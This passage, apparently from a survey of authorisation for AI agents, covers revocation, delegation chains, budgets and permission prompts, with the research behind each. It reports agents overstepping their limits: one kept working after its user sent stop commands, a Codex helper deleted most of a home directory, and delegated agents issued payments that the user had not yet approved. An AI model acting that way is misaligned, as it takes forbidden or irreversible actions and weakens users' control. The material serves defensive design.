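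The researchers then gave models a note and a task. When the notes had lost their source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3 percent of cases and the permitted one in 49.4 percent, so they did not distinguish between the two. Naming the source in the text of the note reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5 percent. A separate label stating what the note could authorise reduced them to 5.8 percent, and combining the label with the named source reduced them to 2.7 percent. A general warning that memory may be unreliable reduced both forbidden and permitted actions to about 26 percent.

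In a test of the whole process, a model labeled each note by finding the message behind it and checking who had sent it. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the agent completed almost the same number of permitted tasks (140, up from 139). This is promising for a measure that takes little work, but the agent completed only 40 percent of the permitted tasks either way, often because the notes had left out what it needed. The labels also record only who said something. If Ruth moves to Boston, the note about Seattle will still be labeled as coming from her, even though it is out of date.

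A list of current permissions can be correct and still not show who should lose a permission when a grant is cancelled. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two companies in which a manager and an agent may both export data. In the first, the agent's permission comes only from the manager, while in the second, the agent also has a separate permission from the company. The list of who may export data is the same in both. If the manager leaves and the company cancels the manager's permission, the agent must stop in the first company but may continue in the second. The system therefore has to record which grants support each permission, as well as who holds it.

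Choi and colleagues prove how much information such a list can leave out. With N people or agents below the owner, there can be N(N − 1)/2 optional grants that don't change anyone's current access but may affect access after a withdrawal. For ten people or agents, that is 45 optional grants, so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different combinations of grants produce the same list. Recording which combination is the real one takes only 45 bits, but it can't be recovered from the list alone.

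Another test used pairs of such histories and counted a pair as solved only if the model answered both correctly. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with a short extract. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart. The score of zero shows that the extracts left out necessary information, not that the model reasoned badly.

In another test, the models had to keep their own notes as grants, withdrawals and expiries came in. Using its notes, Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 61. With an exact record of the grants, Qwen solved 94 and Gemma 88. The exact record would have fit in the space allowed for notes, so lack of room does not explain the difference. Gemma's notes passed the researchers' checks in 30 of the 32 pairs involving expiry dates, but even with those notes it answered only half of the 30 correctly.

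In practice, this means keeping the record of grants outside the model, where a gate can check it. In a small test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 runs without a gate, and all eight took effect. It attempted eight more in another 128 runs with a gate, so its judgement was no better, but the gate blocked them all. The gate needs the full record too, because a list of current permissions doesn't show which ones depended on the manager.

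### How long a permission should last

Giving permissions short lifetimes limits how long a stale one can do harm, but each renewal takes someone's attention or delays the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests lead people to choose broad options such as "remember my approval". Frequent expiry can therefore lead people to grant permission that never expires.

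A simple model shows what the best lifetime depends on. Let T be the lifetime in days, c the cost of asking Ruth to renew, n the number of times a day the agent uses the permission, λ the chance per day that something relevant changes without the system noticing, and L the loss each time the agent uses a stale permission. When λT is small, the average daily cost is about

c/T + nλLT/2.

The first term is the cost of asking. The second is the cost of stale use, since a change comes on average halfway through the period and goes unnoticed until the next renewal. The total is lowest when

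T = √(2c / nλL).

Suppose asking the user takes ten cents' worth of attention, the agent uses the permission once a day, and something relevant changes about once in a hundred days. If a stale use costs fifty cents, the best lifetime for the permission is about six days. If it costs €200, the best lifetime is about eight hours, which is shorter than the day between uses, so the agent should ask every time.

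Permission can safely last longer if the system detects relevant changes. If it detects nine out of ten and stops the agent each time, λ falls to a tenth of its value, and the best lifetime for the fifty-cent case rises from six days to twenty. The model assumes that Ruth notices the problem whenever she renews. If she clicks "yes" without reading, she spends time on renewals without catching any problems, and detection matters even more.

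Many checks can run without prompting Ruth. Software can look up the conference's location every morning. It can also replace the agent's access token every few minutes while her grant is valid, so a stolen token soon stops working. But renewing the token must not extend the grant. If the grant ends on 31 May, the system should issue no more tokens after that date, even if nothing else has changed.

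When a grant runs out during a task, the agent can lose less work by saving its progress and continuing with whatever it is still allowed to do. If Ruth's permission to buy expires at two in the morning, her agent can keep comparing hotels and ask her at breakfast to renew the permission, reminding her what it was for and what the agent has already booked.

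## Withdrawing permission from work already under way

At breakfast Ruth may also decide that she isn't going to Lisbon after all and tell her agent to stop. By then the agent has been working all night, and some of what it started can continue without it.

| What the agent has left behind | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| A message in a car company's queue | The company's software reads it an hour later and books an airport transfer |
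| A scheduled job that checks the fare every night | The job buys the ticket when the fare drops below €250 |
| A second credential, which the agent obtained with its first and passed to a search service | The service keeps using it after the first one stops working |
| A hold on a hotel room | The hotel turns the hold into a paid booking at noon |
| A task at another company's agent | That agent carries on, perhaps with helpers of its own |

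Summer Yue's agent kept going after she sent it commands to stop. Even if Ruth's agent obeyed her at once, she could still have to pay for a car, a flight and a room.

### Four signs that work has stopped

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the signals that systems commonly take as proof that work has stopped. These include an acknowledged cancellation, an ended process, a revoked token and an all-clear from one company. Each proves something useful, but none shows that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause an effect.

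An *acknowledged cancellation* confirms that a request to stop has arrived. The basic rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't provide this confirmation. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), in the 28 July revision, a program cancels a request by sending a notice with the request's number or, over the web, by closing the stream that would have carried the reply. The server should then stop work on the request and send no reply. It may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. A program that receives no reply therefore can't tell whether the server stopped or the notice never arrived.

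If the server finishes the work anyway and sends a reply, the program should ignore it. That makes sense for search results nobody needs any more, but after a payment the reply may be the only sign that the charge went through, so an agent that handles money should at least record the reply.

For long jobs, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a program check a task's progress or ask the server to cancel it. The server acknowledges the cancellation request with an empty reply, but a guide to the protocol calls cancellation "cooperative" and warns that the task may still end in another way. The official documentation lists "cancelled" as a final status and adds "not always honored". Checking the status afterwards gives the program more information than the acknowledgement does, but the status covers only the task itself, not the messages it has already sent or the bookings it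 has already made elsewhere.

Agents from different companies can give each other tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which also has a cancel command. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a program that cancels a task should expect no more updates about it if the other agent supports cancellation. However, an agent can stop sending updates and keep working. Zhu and Wang, citing version 1.0 of A2A, describe cancellation as an attempt, not a guarantee. They don't consider this a defect, because no protocol can promise to stop work that has passed an irreversible point.

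An *ended process* makes no further calls. That was enough for Yue, whose agent ran on her own computer. Ending the process would not cancel the hotel's hold or remove the message from the car company's queue, because both are on other companies' computers.

A *revoked token* no longer gives access once every service knows about the revocation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard procedure for revoking access tokens and refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. The program sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it.

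Servers must let programs revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they do the same for access tokens. If a program revokes its refresh token, a server that supports both should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant. If a program revokes only its access token, the server doesn't have to revoke the refresh token, so the program may still be able to use it to get a new access token.

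Some services check every token with the authorization server, so they can refuse a revoked one on the next call. Others accept *self-contained* tokens, which carry all the information needed to check them. These services don't need to contact the authorization server, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest giving these tokens short lifetimes or building a private link between the authorization server and the service, though the standard does not define that link.

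The procedure is also meant for a program that gives up its own token, and Ruth should not have to rely on a misbehaving agent to do that. The standard allows users to withdraw a grant by other means, but each service decides what those are.

Even immediate revocation affects only later uses of the token. The hotel checked the agent's token when it placed the hold, and it may not check again at noon when it turns the hold into a booking. Other credentials that the agent obtained with the token may also remain valid after the token is revoked.

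An all-clear from one company can be true and still misleading, because it doesn't cover messages in transit between companies. Suppose a travel agency sends a hotel a booking request for Ruth at 9:00. At 9:01 the agency correctly reports that it has no work left for her, because it has handed over the request. The hotel correctly reports the same, because the request has not arrived. At 9:02 the hotel receives the request and books the room.

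### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Stop controls can fail even when all the work is on one computer. In *Stop Means Stop*, which Zhu and Wang cite, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks (ready-made code for building agents): LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs with no language model. Each tool wrote to a log at the moment it took effect, so Khan could check whether any effect came after the framework had reported a stop.

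In all six frameworks, a tool could still cause an effect after its run had been reported as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened with tools on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. Cancelling the run made the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the thread kept running. Python tools that regularly hand control back to the framework stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even that kind of tool kept running. A person who presses "cancel" usually can't tell which kind of tool is running.

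Time limits gave more varied results. In Microsoft's framework and both versions of LangGraph, a tool could still take effect after a timeout was reported, though Khan had to add the time limit from outside in Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect. LlamaIndex passed the test. The OpenAI framework rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt, which at least warns the developer before anyone relies on the limit.

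A refusal can also come too late. Five of the frameworks can request approval before an action, while CrewAI requests it only afterwards. When one step contained both an approval request and a separate action, those five paused for the approval but still carried out the other action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects scheduled alongside the approval request took place before anyone could answer it, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

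Khan then ran LangGraph with real models, and the effect took place during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The models had requested a risky action together with harmless lookups, but the test program put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another. If the approval request had come directly before the risky action on the same branch, only the lookups would have gone ahead early.

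On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, models usually made their changes one at a time. But GPT-4o combined two changes in 9 of its 52 batches that included an action needing approval, so developers can't rely on this. Khan also found 13 public reports of related faults, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to the end after its user had cancelled it. None described an effect that occurred while someone was deciding whether to approve. The reports confirm that some of these faults occur in practice, but not how often.

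Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework from which every tool must request approval before acting. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all further requests from it, including those from threads that are still active. It blocked every failure that Khan had measured on the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only for tools that request approval. A tool approved just before the cancellation can still act, and the gate can't stop work that another company has already accepted.

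### Accounting for everything a grant set in motion

Zhu and Wang's protocol covers work that has spread across several companies. When a grant is withdrawn, the protocol traces everything that depends on it, rather than just one program or token.

1. *Retire the grant.* The service that issues permissions marks the grant as retired in a lasting record. In the same step it fixes the list of services where the grant could still cause an effect, and the list of messages that agents have already sent under it.
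2. *Stop new permissions.* From then on, that service refuses to issue, pass on or enlarge any permission based on the retired grant. Permissions that agents already hold can still work for the moment.
3. *Put up barriers.* Each listed service sets a barrier at its commit point. Anything that reaches the commit point afterwards and relies on the retired grant fails.
4. *Account for earlier effects.* If a service accepted an action before its barrier was up, it issues a receipt for that exact action and confirms that the action can't lead to others.
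5. *Account for messages in transit.* Each message has its own number and must have one final outcome: a service accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired.
6. *Report the result.* A separate verifier combines the evidence and reports "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

In the fifth step, let T be the set of message numbers fixed when the grant was retired, S the set that the senders report and R the set that has final outcomes. The protocol requires

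S = T = R.

Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

A service only has to check whether an action came before or after its own barrier, so it does not need to synchronise its clock with the others. Suppose Ruth withdraws her grant at 9:00:00 and the hotel's barrier goes up at 9:00:04. If the hotel accepts the booking at 9:00:03, the booking stands. The protocol leaves a short period in which a withdrawn permission can still work, as do the reservations used for checks at the commit point.

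The result can still be "stopped" even if something happened after Ruth told the agent to stop, because "stopped" means only that the grant can cause no more effects. She therefore needs to see the receipts as well as the verdict, or she may find out about the hotel from her card statement.

The verifier reports "not stopped" if it has evidence that something is still active, even if other information is missing. If it has no such evidence but a service has not answered or two reports conflict, it reports "cannot tell". It reports "stopped" only when it has accounted for everything. Neither of the other verdicts changes to "stopped" just because time has passed.

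Zhu and Wang prove that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Suppose a car company offers no way to look up or block pending orders. It may have nothing left to do for Ruth, or it may have a delayed order that will go through tonight, and nobody outside the company can tell which. A verifier that reports "stopped" would be wrong if an order is pending, and one that never reports it would withhold the correct answer if nothing is left to do. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar obstacle to human oversight. Overseers need both the power to intervene and enough information, but another company may hold the necessary logs.

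A single company that never answers can therefore prevent a "stopped" verdict indefinitely. A breakdown listing the airline and hotel as stopped and the car company as uncertain would still help Ruth, because she would know whom to call.

### A worker with two grants

The protocol also has to avoid stopping too much. Zhu and Wang's central example is a worker program that two people have separately authorised. Call them Ana and Ben, and suppose the worker orders printed catalogues for their company. Under Ana's grant, it has queued an order and asked the printer to hold a time slot. Ana then withdraws her grant.

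The company cancels the task, revokes the token that started it and ends the local program. But the queue has already accepted the order, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the held slot into a print run. Anyone who relied on the success of those three steps would wrongly conclude that Ana's work had stopped.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the print run, but it would also stop work Ben is entitled to have done. Leaving it running would let it finish Ana's order just because Ben also has a grant. The protocol therefore records which grant each job relies on. Ana's order stops at the printer's barrier unless the system first moves it to Ben's grant. To do that, the system must check that his grant is current and covers exactly the same order, then change the record in one atomic step without enlarging the order.

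Whether a move is possible depends on how the two grants combine. If either one is enough, the sets of grants that can authorise the order are

{{Ana}, {Ben}},

and Ben's grant can take over. If the company requires both people to approve, the only such set is

{{Ana, Ben}},

so Ana's withdrawal ends the permission, whatever Ben wants. *ResidualAuth*'s two companies, where an agent did or did not have a permission independent of its manager's, raise the same question of who may continue. Zhu and Wang add the question of what happens to orders that have already gone out.

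The move depends on how precisely Ben's grant is worded. If it covers "catalogue orders" in general, it will match Ana's order, even if Ben meant only his own catalogues. The system checks his grant but does not have to ask him, so a broad grant could leave him responsible for an order that Ana had tried to stop.

### Which late effects got through

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local system. A separate worker program first scheduled an effect. In the main comparison, the test then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the effect anyway. The cases differed in what else the system had done by then.

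| What the system had done | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Also retired the grant, but put up no barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Also retired the grant and put up a barrier | 0 of 2 |
| Restarted after putting up the barrier | 0 of 1 |
| Used a process that had loaded the old records before the withdrawal | 0 of 1 |

The second row shows why retiring a grant is not enough. Retiring it prevented new permissions, but the worker already had the one it needed. The last row tests a process that started with an out-of-date copy of the records. The process had to reload them before acting, so it could not use the old copy to get past the barrier.

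In other test cases, the verifier reported "cannot tell" when a service offered no way to check its work or when evidence of a barrier was missing, and "not stopped" when a job was still open or a message was still in transit. In a case like Ana and Ben's, the system moved the work to the second grant and allowed it to continue, but when a job needed both grants, the second alone was not enough. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

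The main comparison is well designed, because the same kind of scheduled effect succeeded without a barrier and failed with one. But the table covers only seven runs, and the "effects" were harmless records on the same system, with no requests to outside companies. The results show that the program follows its own rules in these cases, but not how often late effects occur in practice or whether real MCP or A2A services could supply the evidence the protocol requires.

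Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never wrongly reports "stopped" if the list of services is complete, every relevant effect passes through a barrier, and the services report honestly. If an agent had ordered from a company not on the list, the verifier could report "stopped" while that company was still preparing the order.

### What withdrawal cannot do

If the hotel accepted Ruth's booking before its barrier was in place, withdrawing her permission can't undo the booking. Someone has to cancel it, and Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation.

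This creates a problem for a simple "stop" button. If Ruth withdraws every permission at once, her agent may no longer be allowed to cancel the hotel. If it keeps full access so that it can undo its bookings, she has not really stopped it. The system could instead end all permission to buy, list what the agent has already booked, and ask which bookings she wants it to cancel and at what cost. Her answer would give the agent new, much narrower permission.

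Withdrawal also cannot recall information the agent has already sent, such as Ruth's passport number. The protocol's "stopped" verdict covers what the retired grant can still cause, not the information people and systems already have.

The system also can't control a service that offers no way to check or block pending work. A deadline can help if the service enforces it. If the car company discards unconfirmed orders after 24 hours, Ruth can be sure after that time that an unconfirmed order won't go through. A timeout in her own agent doesn't give her that assurance, because it only means the agent has stopped waiting. When a service offers neither a way to check nor an enforced deadline, the agent should treat sending the order as the commit point.

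## Passing permission to other agents

Stopping a task is harder when another company's agent has taken over part of it. The handoff also makes it less clear what the agents were permitted to do, because each agent gets its limits from the one before it.

### Limits that can only shrink

Ruth lets her assistant spend €500 on her next trip, to Madrid. The assistant passes part of that permission to a hotel's booking agent, which uses a payment company's agent to charge her card.

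| Who holds the permission | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant | Travel for the Madrid trip, up to €500 |
| The hotel's agent | One room for two nights, up to €200 |
| The payment company's agent | One charge of €180 for that room |

If the room turns out to cost €230, the hotel's agent can't charge it, even though Ruth's total would cover it. It would need a new permission from the assistant. Nor can it spend the €20 left over from a €180 room on an airport taxi, because its permission covers only the room. This is attenuation. If σᵢ is the set of actions allowed at step i, then

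σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ.

Some tokens let the recipient check that no agent has passed on more permission than it was given. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes one that gains a signed block each time an agent passes it on. The first block states the original limits, and each later block names the next recipient and any narrower limits. The recipient checks the whole chain and rejects the token if any block allows more than the one before it. An agent can narrow this token without contacting the server that issued it, whereas under OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token.

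The Decentralized Identity Foundation considers it a mistake to ban agents from passing on any permission. An agent that can't give a helper a narrow permission may share its own login instead, which gives the helper all of the agent's access.

Attenuation does not ensure that the limits are sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a model may decide how much permission to pass on. If the assistant lets the hotel's agent spend €450 on a room that should cost €200, every check still passes. An agent may also combine permissions from different people. If Ruth and a colleague each let the hotel's agent spend €200 on a room, it might book them a €400 suite that neither agreed to.

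### Counting the money once

Suppose the assistant gives €200 each to a hotel agent, a train agent and a museum agent. Each permission is well below €500, but together they allow €600. Attenuation checks only that each agent's share bᵢ is within the total B, while a budget also requires

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

Even one agent can overspend by using its €200 token at two shops that each check only the limit written on it. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the budget in Prakash's tokens is this kind of limit, so the software running the agents has to track total spending.

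One solution is to count spending centrally, with reservations like those used at the commit point. In *Provable Authority* (2026), each reservation counts against both the limit per transaction and the overall limit. After two reservations of €200, Ruth's budget has €100 left, so the third fails. But an agent can't spend while it is cut off from the counter. Zhu and Wang prove that this is unavoidable for money not assigned to any agent, because two agents that can't communicate might both spend it.

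The alternative is to divide the money beforehand, so that each agent has a share that no other agent can use. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, does this within a single program. Splitting a budget destroys the original and creates two smaller ones. If an assistant with €500 passes on €200, it keeps a new budget of €300, and the programming language rejects any code that tries to spend the original €500. Agents can then work without a central counter, but the others can't use an agent's spare money until that agent returns it.

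Taking back unused permission creates another risk. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its permission, which B then uses to make a second payment. A's original request then goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

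To prevent this, their protocol never releases money just because time has passed. A payment with an unknown outcome counts against the budget until the receiving service proves what happened or the system writes the money off. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

The total spending limit held in simulated crashes, retries and late payments, but Zhu and Wang did not test the protocol in a working business. The protocol assumes that every payment passes through a gate that reports outcomes correctly. Its caution also means that €200 may stay locked for Ruth if a hotel's server never replies.

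### Instructions that fade as agents repeat them

Software can copy a spending limit exactly because it is a number, but other limits are written as sentences, and agents often reword a task when they hand it on. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to such limits in 600 office tasks with no attacker involved. In one task, the user wants the agents to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but to issue nothing until the user approves. The agents have the tools to issue the payments without approval.

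A single agent took a forbidden action in at most 1 percent of tasks. Systems with one level of supervising agents did so in 2.7 percent of tasks, and systems with three levels did so in 19.8 percent. The larger systems also had more workers, so the extra levels may not explain the whole increase. Networks of equal agents with no supervisor stayed below 1 percent but completed only about 86 percent of tasks, compared with 97 percent for the supervised systems.

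Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a helper agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the computer's files, which the request had not authorised.

The researchers compared two defences. Checking every action against the user's original request reduced forbidden actions with all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points. The other defence passed down the chain a policy that could only get narrower. It blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points.

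The second result shows a risk in how systems apply attenuation. If a supervisor leaves out a permission a worker needs, and permissions may never grow, no one further down can restore it. It is therefore worth keeping the original request where the gate can read it. That is easy within one company, but the hotel's agent has probably never seen what Ruth wrote to her assistant.

### Identifying the user, the agent and the delegation

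The hotel needs at least some assurance that Ruth sent the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. They call this *authenticated delegation*. Their credential contains information about each part of the relationship:

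- **The user:** a link to an established identity, such as an email or work account.
- **The agent:** a unique identifier and a description of its properties, including its limitations.
- **The delegation:** what the agent may do and in which contexts, with a cryptographic signature that ties the permission to the user.

The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who has logged in. As with delegation under OAuth Token Exchange, the agent keeps its own identity, but the credential also lists what the agent can't do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal is designed for users who can view everything in a patient's file, but the agent can read only text and skips a specialist's video. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard note that it did not use all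 the information. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

The receiving agent has to prove its identity too, or Ruth's assistant might send her payment card details to an impostor. Agents that use the A2A protocol describe themselves in an agent card, but Prakash notes that no independent proof backs this description. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly concludes that MCP and A2A make agents easier to connect but don't establish that a delegation is trustworthy.

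### Tracing an action back to a person

When several agents have handled a task, an investigator needs to know every handoff. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps this history in one token. The token starts with the identity of the person who authorised the task, a plain-language statement of what they authorised, some limits and an expiry time, which is 24 hours later by default. Each agent then adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of its action. The signature on each entry covers all the earlier ones, so changing an old entry invalidates every signature from that point on.

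A recipient can check the token with the issuer's public key, the session number and a clock, without contacting anyone, which is useful when connections are unreliable. But like a self-contained OAuth token, an HDP token can still pass this check until it expires, even if Ruth has withdrawn her permission.

HDP records limits but relies on other software to enforce them. In its first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry proves that the issuer recorded a handoff, but not that the named agent made it. An attacker could also trick a genuine agent into recording a harmless summary of a harmful action. The protocol is therefore more useful for investigating an action than for preventing one.

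*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for US government agencies, enforces limits by routing every handoff through a central service that agents can't instruct. The service issues a new token only if its scope fits within the previous token's scope. Each token contains a fingerprint of the token before it, so an investigator can follow the chain back to the person who made the request.

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. An intake agent gives a records agent permission only to read the citizen's records. When the records agent tries to send data outside, the service blocks the call. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, and the service blocks the profile because profiles are not on the list of allowed outputs.

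SentinelAgent stopped all 150 attacks in Patil's test and blocked none of the 366 legitimate actions. But Patil designed both the system and the test, and built each attack so that at least one of the system's checks could catch it. On its own, the check on whether a subtask matched the user's intent missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks. The fixed limits on calls and outputs caught those attacks, but Patil accepts that an attack could get through if it used a permitted call, produced a permitted type of output and was described in innocent terms.

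The design also does not record consent, so tracing an action back to a person does not establish that they agreed to it. For example, a chain can lead back to the citizen who applied for benefits without showing which medical records she agreed to share, or for what purpose.

### The same payment by two routes

Suppose the hotel's agent asks to charge €180 to Ruth's card. The assistant may have permitted it to book the room, or may have asked it only to compare prices. The payee, amount and card are the same either way, so a check of the payment alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

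*Same Action, Different Justification*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested this with matched pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair ended in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and details, but only one had a valid justification. A defence succeeded if it allowed the justified action and refused the other. The pairs fell into five groups, based on what was wrong with the unauthorised case.

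Filters for suspicious words separated none of the pairs. A language model that saw the user's request and the final action separated the pairs in the two groups where the request revealed the difference, but scored zero on the other three groups. One of those three tested whether a verifiable chain connected the action to the user, and there the model usually erred by allowing an action it should have refused.

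More capable models did not solve the problem, since they can't make up for information missing from their input. *Same Action, Different Justification* reports that three judges scored near zero when the difference lay in the delegated scope or in whether the chain could be verified, although their results on ambiguous requests varied.

The path-aware check, Causal-Chain Authorization, separated all the pairs and typically took 0.1 milliseconds. It received trusted records of where the request began, what scope the agents had passed on and whether the log covered the whole path, and it compared the action with the user's intent. The pairs differed in the facts these records supplied, so the perfect score shows that the records are sufficient for this test, but not that companies can produce them reliably. HDP's first version, for example, could not prove which agent made each handoff.

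A valid path also doesn't guarantee that the information sent along it is true. For example, a properly authorised hotel agent could pass on a false price. The check also can't handle evidence that matters only under certain conditions.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to delegation limits, handoffs and withdrawals. It tests four situations in which the requested operation is the same and only the evidence of permission differs. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of them wrong.

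### When a confidence score crosses to another company

The €200 limit means the same to the hotel as to Ruth's assistant. Suppose the assistant also reports that it is 92 percent confident Ruth would like the room. Bhatia and Neuman argue that this number loses its meaning when it reaches another company, because that company doesn't receive the conversation and reasoning behind it.

If the hotel's agent accepts the score, it relies on a judgement it can't check, made under another company's standards. It could make its own estimate, but it doesn't have Ruth's original messages. The assistant could send those messages with the score, but they might reveal things the hotel doesn't need to know to sell her a room, such as that she is travelling for a medical appointment or has recently separated from her husband.

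Bhatia and Neuman connect this privacy cost to *contextual integrity*, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Ruth told her assistant about the appointment so it could plan around it, but that does not make it appropriate for a hotel to store the conversation. Bhatia and Neuman extend the theory from data to judgements, because an estimate formed in one setting may not be valid in another.

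They consider a bare score "worse than passing nothing, if naively trusted". An agent may treat a score of 92 percent as an established fact, whereas a missing score makes the lack of information obvious. They conclude that a system should refuse to act on a score from another company unless it can assess the score independently.

Lenders can compare credit scores with later defaults, but the hotel has no such check on an estimate of Ruth's wishes. So the fact that a bank can use a credit score without reading the borrower's bills doesn't show that the hotel can rely on the estimate without seeing the evidence behind it. Even if the assistant's company published how well its agent predicts users' answers, the hotel would have to trust those figures and assume that Ruth's case resembled the ones behind them.

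In the strongest version of their claim, Bhatia and Neuman conjecture that confidence can't cross between companies at all without the underlying data. Even if the conjecture is false, there is a practical case against relying on such scores, because a well-tested score would still only predict Ruth's answer. If her permission doesn't cover the room, the assistant can ask her and send the hotel a signed approval for that room at that price. The hotel can check the approval without reading her conversation.

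## What to ask people, how often, and what a refusal costs them

Ruth's signed approval settles whether her assistant may book a more expensive room, but getting it takes some of her attention. A system could ask her before every action. It could also ask her once for a standing rule, such as "never delete anything", and apply it to later actions. A third option is to have a second model review each action and ask her only about the doubtful ones.

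### What current agents offer and what they enforce

*How Agents Ask for Permission* tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by changing each permission setting and checking what the agent did.

| Agent | What the user could choose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that needed permission | No way to approve anything in advance |
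| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It used Gmail in its remote browser without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or automated review for a whole session | No way to use automated review for some tools only |
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | It created an email draft under "Needs approval" without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | No way to withdraw access within the app, and old sessions kept it when reopened |

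Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer they could barely see or control. Withdrawing permission is a particular problem in old Claude Cowork sessions, because a user may assume that permission to delete files ended with the task.

The 21 research proposals in the survey are better at enforcement. Twelve enforce permissions through fixed checks or the user's decisions instead of a model's judgement. Twelve also reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting people write rules in ordinary words. But only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. None combines low effort for the user with formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

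Automated review is spreading. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for several paid plans. In October, the company announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on three of those plans, although the safety figures it had published covered only Claude Code.

### How closely people read prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. But a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well users would spot a dangerous command.

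An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. They worked in a practice coding environment, and in each session a research company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

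Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits *habituation*, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Part of the drop may instead reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts had clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people protecting their own work might do better than these testers, who had no files of their own to lose.

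Many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

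*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

Attention also depends on the request. Roughly three-quarters said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. These are self-reports, and the experiment with planted commands suggests that people may overrate their vigilance. Still, the answers support reserving prompts for consequential or surprising actions.

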